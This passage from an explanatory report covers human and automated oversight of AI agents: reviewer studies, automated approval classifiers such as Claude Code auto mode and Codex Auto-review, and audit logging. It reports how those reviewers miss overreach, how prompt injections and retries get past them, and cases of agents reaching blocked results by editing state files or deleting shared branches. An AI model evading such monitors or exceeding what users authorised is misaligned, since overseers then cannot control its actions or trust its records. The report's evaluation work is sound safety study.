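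People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. A manager couldn't use these ratings to compare two reviewers, because some people give higher ratings than others.

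The logs show where the checking broke down:

| What the participant did | Silently faulty tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without a targeted check. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Many people reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In the billing task, even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have missed the problem, but a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should then be zero. In five tasks, participants had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

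People fixed 51% of the silent faults in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of them recognised the fault. They may have learned to check better, or just learned that the experiment contained traps, as one participant suspected.

Eye-tracking didn't reliably show whether people were checking well. Across all participants, people's eyes made fewer stops per minute on tasks where they fixed the fault (147) than on tasks where they didn't (167). Among the 16 people who caught one fault and missed the other, the difference was reversed. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish the two outcomes either.

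Keyboard logs were more useful. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the fault, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking during that time. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so finding the fault partly explains the longer reviews. A log that records only whether a reviewer opened an item and clicked around in it would be very weak evidence of whether they checked it.

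### What failing and passing tests do to attention

A visible failure might also make people more careful with the next task. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but one of the 11 that came after an intervening correct task. Dissanayake and colleagues tentatively suggest that the extra alertness fades quickly.

That is plausible, but only six people contributed those 11 tasks. Participants also fixed 39% of the silent faults that came before the visible one in a round. If their alertness had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Chance probably explains some of the drop, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty.

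Tests can also contain mistakes made by the people or models that write them. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are short checks that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions. Current models would make fewer mistakes, but it isn't clear that the remaining ones would be easier to spot.

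### Making an agent's trace easier to review

Much of what agents do has no tests, so a reviewer may have to read the trace, the record of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how to present traces. Each study involved Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, and 12 employees of a large technology company.

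In the first study, participants used the existing trace, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

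The second study tried three shorter designs on finished work:

| Design | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Written answer with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. The reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers are more informative. People often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the process, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price halfway through.

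The third study compared the original display with one that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is only two more correct judgements out of 48. Judging from the published averages, participants found 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and the two extra correct judgements came from no longer rejecting correct answers. With the new display, people who found an error took 230 seconds instead of 271.

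The new design also made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new design and 3.64 with the old one. With the new design, they were more confident when they missed an error than when they found one (4.23). Green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers filled in the list by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick.

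In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) got a similar result with 14 people. Their tool reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. It cut the average time for a correct judgement from 168 seconds to 130. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the right answer 68% of the time with the tool and 61% without it, a difference of two tasks out of 28 that could easily be due to chance.

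A third design clearly improved accuracy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had 20 people judge finished runs that all contained an error. They judged correctly in seven of 23 sessions with only a chat window and a list of completed steps, and in 15 of 23 when they also had a graph of the run. They could open any step in the graph to see its inputs and outputs, and those who succeeded mostly compared several sources of evidence. Access to these inputs and outputs may be why the graph helped more than the flowchart.

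However, every run was faulty, so someone who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score. The experiment can't show how many good runs people would reject when using the graph.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A trace follows the agent's path, which can narrow what a reviewer thinks about. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this narrowing in people who supervised an agent while it worked. Dark patterns are website designs that push users into choices they might not want, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone on websites with such designs. For eight other tasks, they watched a recording of OpenAI's agent Operator and could pause or stop it.

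People avoided 10 of the 16 designs more often when supervising than when working alone. For example, 80% avoided the pre-ticked box when supervising and 33% when alone. Nobody fell for four of the designs in either condition, and more people fell for the remaining two when supervising. One of those two pressed users to register an account they didn't need, which 40% avoided when alone and 25% when supervising. Each of these percentages comes from only about a dozen people.

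Operator was responsible for some of this success. In an earlier test without supervision, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors did worst on those five, where the agent left the decision to them.

People were also more cautious as supervisors. They often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping counted as avoiding the dark pattern even if they hadn't noticed it. They noticed manipulation less often when supervising, reporting none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. One participant said of the products the agent passed over, "I did not even see other ones."

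Supervising was also mentally demanding. Eight people described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

Tang and colleagues tested agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as well as Operator and Claude's computer-use agent. Newer models have superseded all of these, so the results for the agents are out of date. The finding that people's attention narrows will probably hold for longer, because someone who reviews a better agent's trace still sees the product it chose and not the ones it never opened.

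### From the laboratory to a sampled review

The catch rates in these experiments are poor predictors of how many faults reviewers at a particular company would catch. With groups of 12 to 36 people, the experiments can detect a large effect, but they can't distinguish a small improvement from chance or rule one out. In each study of finished agent work, at least a third of the items had a hidden fault. As in most of the approval experiments, this gave people more reason to keep looking than they would have in most real work.

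In other ways, the experiments may understate how much reviewers catch. Participants were checking unfamiliar work with nothing at stake, and one programmer admitted to making less effort because "these tasks felt low stakes". A clerk who knows the returns policy and has to answer for mistakes might catch more. The sessions were also too short to show whether reviewers improve or get bored over months.

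Differences between faults matter more for planning than the average detection rate. A reviewer who checks 5% of the work and catches 39% of the faults in it would first notice a repeated fault after about 51 occurrences. If the fault were as hard to see as the one in the scheduling task, it would take about 240. Before paying for a larger sample, a company should find out which kinds of fault its reviewers miss, for instance by planting several kinds in the work they check.

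The review should also require more than a "reviewed" mark. For a refund, the reviewer could write down the delivery date, the rule that applies and any earlier refunds, copying each from the shop's own records instead of the agent's summary. This would take longer, and none of these studies tested it, but it would be hard to do without looking at the facts that decide the case.

If a reviewer discovers that the agent overlooks earlier refunds, the shop can add a test that fails whenever the total refunded is more than the customer paid, so reviewers no longer have to spot that fault themselves. But each new test also makes a clean result look more convincing, so the screen should list what the tests don't cover. A general warning may not be enough. The programmers had been told that their tests were basic, but one still explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

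## Tests of automated reviewers that replace the approval prompt

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor now offer automated reviewers to replace the approval prompt in their programming agents. In published tests, these reviewers missed from under 1% to 81% of harmful actions, depending largely on which actions the testers chose.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature in March as a research preview, and all Claude Code users could turn it on by July. Its reviewer is a model called the classifier. Most actions never reach it, because Claude Code handles each one in a fixed order:

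1. It applies any standing rules that the user or company has set, except "allow" rules so broad that they would permit almost any code.
2. It lets Claude use tools on a safe list, which can only read, search or plan.
3. It lets Claude edit files inside the project folder, apart from some protected ones. Programmers usually keep a history of these files, so they can review and reverse the edits.
4. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
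5. If the first stage would block the action, the classifier gets the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
6. If the second stage also blocks it, Claude gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the person gets approval prompts again.

In one example from Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). Claude listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a group of them. Under auto mode, the classifier should block the deletion, because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Claude could then delete just those copies, or ask the user.

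The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because an agent could use them to persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, because an attacker's instructions usually arrive in a file or web page. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on cases of overreach. It missed the fewest of these cases when it received only tool calls, but it then also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

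Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't determine whether Claude looked up or made up a detail the user never mentioned, such as the ID in a command to cancel job abc123. Claude itself still reads files and web pages, which can contain prompt injections, so a separate program scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like one.

In March the classifier had just over 20 block rules, and by November Anthropic's documentation listed more than 40. The rules cover irreversible deletion, changes to live systems and sending private data outside, as well as Claude's attempts to approve its own code or start another agent without supervision. Exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing software that the project already lists.

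Most blocks can be lifted by the user, but only with a specific request. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A few hard blocks, including the one on sending private data outside, apply whatever the user says. Users can also tighten the limits, for example by telling Claude not to push anything. Unlike a "never" rule, such a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session, because the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation.

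### The March 2026 results

Anthropic first tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first set was 10,000 real, harmless tool calls made by its employees' agents. The second was 52 real cases of overreach, from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data theft missed |
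|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage prevents many interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 harmless actions and let fewer than one harmful action through. The two stages together would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions and let one or two harmful ones through.

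With a 0.4% chance of a false block on each call, an agent that makes 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one. This is why auto mode lets Claude continue after a refusal instead of stopping the job.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false-block rate. It is 17%, or nine of 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's cases also include only overreach that somebody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of the overreach that nobody noticed.

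In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

### When the request is ambiguous

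Mistakes about consent should be more common when requests are vague. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for work on servers and software releases. The user's goal was always clear, but the request left open the exact target, how much the agent could change or how risky the job was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

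Part of the problem was that the classifier never checks edits to files inside the project, and these made up more than a third of the 253 actions. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the file that recorded the system's state. This was most common in one group of clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 93% of the harmful actions.

Even on the 160 actions it did review, the classifier did no better than chance. It blocked about 30% of the harmful ones and 32% of the harmless ones.

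Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. The exact percentage also depends on their judgment of what each vague request authorised, which reasonable people could dispute. The gap in coverage doesn't depend on that judgment, and it remained as of November, when Claude Code let most edits inside the project run without review.

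### The August 2026 tests

Before making auto mode a default in August, Anthropic added two outside tests to its comparison with 1,053 human testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the classifier again, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

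Probably little of that improvement came from studying the attacks Apollo shared. Among the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, the new one would have missed just under 8% of them.

Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks there were or whether it paid Apollo. It also gives no false-block rate for the new classifier, which could have missed fewer attacks just by blocking more actions overall.

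Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios and ran each one 10 times. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside a test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with OpenAI's automated reviewer on.

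These results provide little evidence about how well auto mode's classifier works. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded against recent Claude models 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The reviewer apparently stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

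None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If they were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If only the 72 separate scenarios are counted, that limit rises to about 4%.

Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so it didn't test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The test also didn't cover a new version of OpenAI's reviewer, released shortly before Anthropic published the results. The most important limitation is that the attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the current product.

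Less than three weeks later, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher, Rehberger, got past auto mode with Opus 5 in three or four of every five runs, depending on the version of the attack. Five runs per version are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the risk isn't zero. Willison, who had asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result, would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a successful attack can't do much.

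### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex agent works inside a sandbox that limits what it can do. OpenAI's automated reviewer, Auto-review, mainly judges the agent's requests to leave the sandbox, along with calls to connected apps that would otherwise need a person's approval.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

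Few interruptions are good only if the reviewer stops the right actions. OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous ones to measure this, so Trębacz and colleagues relied heavily on artificial cases:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Artificial overreach | 90.3% denied |
| Artificial prompt injection, three kinds of attack | 99.3% denied |
| Artificial prompt injection, all kinds | 90.2% denied |
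| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% of runs had at least one denial |

The higher result for prompt injection covers only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Adding destructive deletion and tampering lowers it by nine points. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed these attacks because they weren't serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. That may be right, but the people who built the reviewer also decided which of its misses mattered.

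The first row measures agreement with users, which isn't quite a false-block rate. People approve many things they shouldn't, so some of the 0.9% that Auto-review denied may have been correct denials. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in any of these tests, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty as they can for Anthropic's 52 cases. OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate for overreach isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because one set of cases is artificial and the other is real.

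OpenAI uses a separate reviewer, Auto-review, because an agent trained to finish its task may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. If Auto-review denies a request, Codex gets the reason and must find a substantially safer method or ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation page, Codex ends its current turn after three denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but Auto-review also checks the retry and can deny it again.

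### Cursor's reviewer

Cursor, which makes a programming editor with built-in agents, also calls its reviewer Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a small, fast model that reviews only actions not already covered by a sandbox or a list of allowed commands. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this model can open project files before it decides. This matters for a command like `python script.py`, which could do almost anything depending on what the script contains.

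Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, plus artificial dangerous cases. It ran the same cases repeatedly. When the results were inconsistent, such as six approvals and four blocks, the developers usually concluded that their instructions were unclear. Repeated testing is useful because an agent that can retry a blocked action will eventually get it approved by an inconsistent reviewer.

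In use, the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate or false-block rate, so these figures show that the reviewer rarely interrupts users, but not whether it is safe. The reviewer is already the default for new users.

### What each reviewer can judge

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
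|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Most actions except reading, searching and editing project files | A request to leave the sandbox, or a call that needs approval | An action outside the sandbox and the list of allowed commands |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, project instructions and tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and tool calls with their results | The action in context, and any project files it opens |
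| After a refusal | The agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way | The agent gets a reason and must find a safer way or ask | The agent gets an explanation and can choose another step |
| When a person takes over | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When Codex asks, or when repeated denials end its turn | When a block leads to a prompt, with no fixed number given |

Codex's sandbox leaves its reviewer less to check. If Auto-review approves a harmful request by mistake, only that action leaves the sandbox, and the next one needs a new request. Auto mode can also run with a sandbox, but without one, a harmful command that the reviewer misses can use everything the user's account can reach. However, Codex can delete a day's unsaved work inside its own folder without any review. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox, for example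 by adding a folder the agent often uses, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

The reviewers also get different evidence. OpenAI's receives tool results, so it can check where a file name or job number came from, but those results can also contain an attacker's text. Anthropic's doesn't receive them, which avoids most of that risk but leaves it without that information. Nobody has published a test that changes only this feature in both products, so it isn't clear which choice is better overall.

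None of these reviewers has the evidence to judge every kind of action. A reviewer checking a refund agent's actions could stop the agent from emailing the customer file to a stranger, because the tool call shows the attachment and the recipient. But the reviewer couldn't judge whether a refund was owed without seeing the ticket.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

The same lack of evidence affects shell commands, because a command often runs code stored in another file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two projects that use the same command, `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A file in each project determines what the command deletes, and in one of the projects it also deletes the source code.

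The proposed alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection. It records what changed, which sensitive files the command read and whether the command tried to connect to anything. A reviewing model gets a short report of these effects. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and restores the earlier state if it refuses.

In October, Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode on two sets of tasks. One had 682 requests where the obvious approach does damage, such as leaking a password. The other had 102 harmless-looking requests to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file.

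| | Risky requests: ended in harm | Risky requests: completed safely | Hidden harm: ended in harm | Hidden harm: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% |

Runs in auto mode caused slightly less harm than runs without approval, but also completed fewer tasks. This comparison is weak because the runs without approval used a different harness. Comparing auto mode with Caper is fairer because both ran in Claude Code with the same agent and reviewing model.

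However, the researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and replaced auto mode's usual classifier model with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Neither model is Anthropic's, so the results test auto mode's design, not the product that customers get. The researchers were also comparing auto mode with a system of their own. A stronger classifier might do better on the risky requests, but it would struggle with the hidden harm because the material it receives doesn't contain the necessary information.

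Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Auto mode blocked the key command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the same share of the twins. Without the report of effects, a stricter reviewer blocked many more dangerous commands, but also 61.8% of the twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins.

When a model read the files and predicted the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, about as low as with Caper. The reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins, because a prediction didn't give it enough certainty to approve them. Cursor's reviewer can also read files and might have a similar problem, but this experiment didn't test it.

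Caper added about half a second to each approved command, plus around three seconds for the model's decision. Its main limit is that it can only undo changes inside the sealed copy, so a refund desk couldn't use it to try out a payment or an email and then take it back. A malicious program could also detect the trial run and delay its harmful actions until later. The tests didn't include such a program.

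### Replies to the main objections

Critics object that an automated reviewer guarantees nothing, and the companies agree. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and say they don't expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. They add that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do its damage inside the sandbox.

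They reply that the realistic alternative is approval fatigue or no checks at all, and that a reviewer that misses 10% or even 20% of harmful actions is much better than either. This is convincing for routine programming, but less so for people who actually examine every action. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them, and advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

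For actions that must never happen, a company can still set firm rules that take effect before the classifier runs. In Anthropic's system, an individual developer can add an exception that overrides the company's ordinary instructions to the classifier, but not its hard blocks or "never" rules.

The objection that Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own products is harder to answer. They chose most of the test cases, and both earn more if customers let agents run for longer. Outside tests gave much worse results, but they used deliberately ambiguous requests or substitute models. None of these tests measured auto mode as it ran in November 2026, so the actual miss rate for customers could be well above or below 17%.

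A reviewer may also share the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's classifier is usually Claude Sonnet 5, and if that model isn't available, Claude Code normally uses the agent's own model instead. If the agent wrongly reads a vague request as permission, a related model may read it the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations stops the agent from persuading the reviewer, but the two can still reach the same wrong conclusion independently.

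Tests with artificial attacks hardly measure this problem, because the tester writes an action that is clearly wrong, whereas real overreach happens when the agent's own judgment has failed. In Anthropic's March results, the reviewer missed 17% of real overreach but only 5.7% of artificial data theft. This difference fits the concern but doesn't prove it, because data theft may just be easier to recognise. A better test would compare how well reviewers from several companies catch real mistakes made by one company's agent.

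An agent can try again after the classifier blocks an action. At a 17% miss rate, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one of three independent attempts gets through. The chance is probably lower in practice, because the classifier tends to classify similar attempts the same way and Claude is instructed not to work around a block. The limit of three blocks in a row is meant to bring in a person if all three attempts are blocked.

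That protection has become weaker when nobody is present. In March, a run without a user ended once it reached the limit. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, the action was still blocked but Claude kept working. This is more convenient for long overnight jobs but gives a persistent agent more chances to get past the reviewer. With 10 independent attempts, the 43% would rise to 84%.

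### Changes to the defaults since August

Auto mode became the default in August for individual subscribers and small teams, while companies on the Enterprise plan had to opt in. Soon after 25 September, Anthropic extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and through every cloud provider. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this wider default for the version current on 12 November.

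Sessions still start in manual mode when the organisation has Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, or when Claude Code runs without a user. In runs without a user, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Company administrators can also choose another default or turn auto mode off.

Anthropic has also widened the checks. Since 23 September, in sessions where Anthropic's servers do the reviewing, shell commands that only read files or run in a sandbox have to pass review too. Since 6 November, in sessions that connect through a company's own gateway or have usage reporting turned off, Claude Code asks the user or refuses the action if the server can't check it. Previously, it fell back on its own classifier.

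On 22 October, Anthropic announced the largest extension of auto mode, which takes it beyond programming. The mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organisations. In November, Anthropic's set-up tool for hosted agents began applying a similar policy by default to new agents' built-in tools.

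Anthropic says it used the findings from its August tests to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. A reviewer tuned on shell commands and code repositories may be better or worse at judging emails, calendar invitations or shared documents, and the August results don't show which.

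## Audit logs: what they record and what the law requires

An audit log records what an agent did. People need this record to check an automated reviewer's decisions afterwards or to review a sample of the agent's finished work. For each action, the log should show who asked for what, which agent acted, what it did, who or what allowed the action, and the result.

### One refund, written out

Suppose the refund agent pays $40 for a damaged kettle, well within its $100 limit. A useful entry might look like this:

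| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Requested 2 December 2026, 14:03:07 UTC, and paid two seconds later |
| Request | Ticket 88213: the customer writes that the kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund |
| Acting for | The refund desk, whose ticket system assigned the job |
| Agent | Refund agent 1, using its own account, with the payments manager as its named owner |
| Software | The versions of the model, the harness and the agent's instructions |
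| What the agent had read | Order 5512 (one kettle, $40, delivered 29 November, no earlier refunds) and version 12 of the returns policy |
| Tool and exact arguments | Issue refund: order 5512, amount $40.00 |
| Permission | Allowed by the standing rule for refunds up to $100. The payment system checked it, and no person reviewed it |
| Result | $40.00 paid to the original card, with the payment system's transaction number |

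The exact arguments matter because a summary such as "refunded the customer" would also describe a refund on the wrong order. If the agent misread the returns policy, the shop can use the recorded policy version to list every refund the agent paid under it. If a clerk had approved the refund, the entry should also include what the approval screen showed, since people's decisions depend heavily on it.

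Logs need to record refused requests too. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, May version), written by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests an alert when an agent repeatedly fails to call a tool. A log that records only successful refunds couldn't trigger that alert.

The harness should record each request before making the call and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the missing result shows that someone needs to find out whether the payment went through, and only then try again if needed. The model shouldn't write the log itself, because it could describe its own actions wrongly. The payment system also keeps records, which the shop can compare with the harness's log every night. If the payment system made 32 refunds and the harness recorded 31, one refund bypassed the harness or its entry is missing.

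### What happened, and why

Security teams already collect logs from employees' computers. OpenAI explains that these logs mostly record events, such as a program starting, a file changing or an attempt to open a network connection. The security team still has to work out why Codex acted and what the user wanted.

Suppose a security log shows that Codex read a settings file and then tried to connect to an unfamiliar website. An engineer may have asked Codex to test a new supplier's service, or a web page may have contained hidden instructions to send the file to an attacker. The log could look the same in both cases.

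Codex can export records of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool call results, and connections that the network proxy allowed or refused. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data, so a company can store the records alongside its other security logs.

At OpenAI, an AI triage agent reads these logs before people do. When security software reports that Codex did something unusual, the agent examines the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approvals and any relevant network decision. The security team then uses the agent's analysis to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need investigation.

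OpenAI doesn't report how many alerts the triage agent handles or how often its analysis is right. An attacker's text that misled Codex might also mislead the triage agent. The process OpenAI describes also starts with an alert. An email to the wrong person may look ordinary and trigger no alert, in which case the triage agent wouldn't review it.

Even a full log can't establish exactly why a model acted. Many agents write out their reasoning, but IMDA warns that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what they do. It can still provide clues. When Google and Singapore's government tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application didn't need. In its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes treated these details as relevant or assumed it had to include everything it had received. The testers could then write more specific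 instructions.

### When the agent uses a person's login

The refund agent has its own account, so the payment system's records also identify it. Other agents use a clerk's login. If the payment system records that a clerk paid $64 on order 5518, the clerk may have paid it personally, or the agent may have paid it, either at the clerk's request or because of instructions hidden in a ticket. The clerk couldn't prove which of these happened, and could falsely blame the agent for a payment the clerk made.

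IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify, and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The log should also record the capacity in which the agent acted, because the same agent might work for a particular clerk during the day and independently at night.

A separate account isn't always possible, since some outside services only have accounts for people. The harness can still record the agent's name, the clerk's name and the service's transaction number for each call, so that an investigator can match the harness's records to the service's. This only works if the agent can't use the clerk's login outside the harness. If the agent finds the clerk's password in a file and logs in directly, the service's records will show only the clerk.

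OpenAI requires its engineers to use Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which makes their Codex activity available in the company's compliance logs. OpenAI can then identify both the engineer and the agent, but an outside service may still have only the engineer's name.

Sub-agents make attribution harder. Surapani and colleagues divide authority into five layers: the human user, the company that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. They argue that a company should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. According to their review, few documented deployments reliably do all three. In their example of an $847 flight, the payment record would have to name the user, the main agent and the second agent, which made the payment.

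### Detecting changes to a log

A log is weak evidence if the person it incriminates can edit it. Attackers may also want to delete signs of a break-in, and an agent that can write to the log's folder could overwrite the log by accident. IMDA recommends making sure nobody can delete the records of an agent's failures. A sensible first step is to send each entry to a separate system that the agent's account can't change.

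A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and the same text always produces the same code. In a chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code for the entry before it.

A toy version that can be checked by hand multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the order number and the refund in dollars, and keeps the last three digits as the new code. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code.

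| Entry | Order | Refund | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5512 | $40 | 0 × 7 + 5512 + 40 = 5552 | 552 |
| 2 | 5518 | $64 | 552 × 7 + 5518 + 64 = 9446 | 446 |
| 3 | 5523 | $25 | 446 × 7 + 5523 + 25 = 8670 | 670 |

Suppose someone changes the second refund from $64 to $14. The calculation now gives 396, which doesn't match the stored code, 446. If they also replace 446 with 396, the third entry stops matching, because its code should now be 320 instead of 670. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every code up to the end of the log. Even then, anyone who had kept a copy of the original final code, 670, could tell that the log had changed.

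The toy function is easy to cheat because someone could lower the refund by $50 and raise the order number by 50 without changing the code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which compute the code from every character of an entry, and there is no publicly known practical way to find a different entry with the same code.

Without an outside copy of the final hash, an administrator who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain or remove the most recent entries undetected. Even with that copy, a hash chain cannot reveal an entry that was false when the harness wrote it, or an action that nobody logged.

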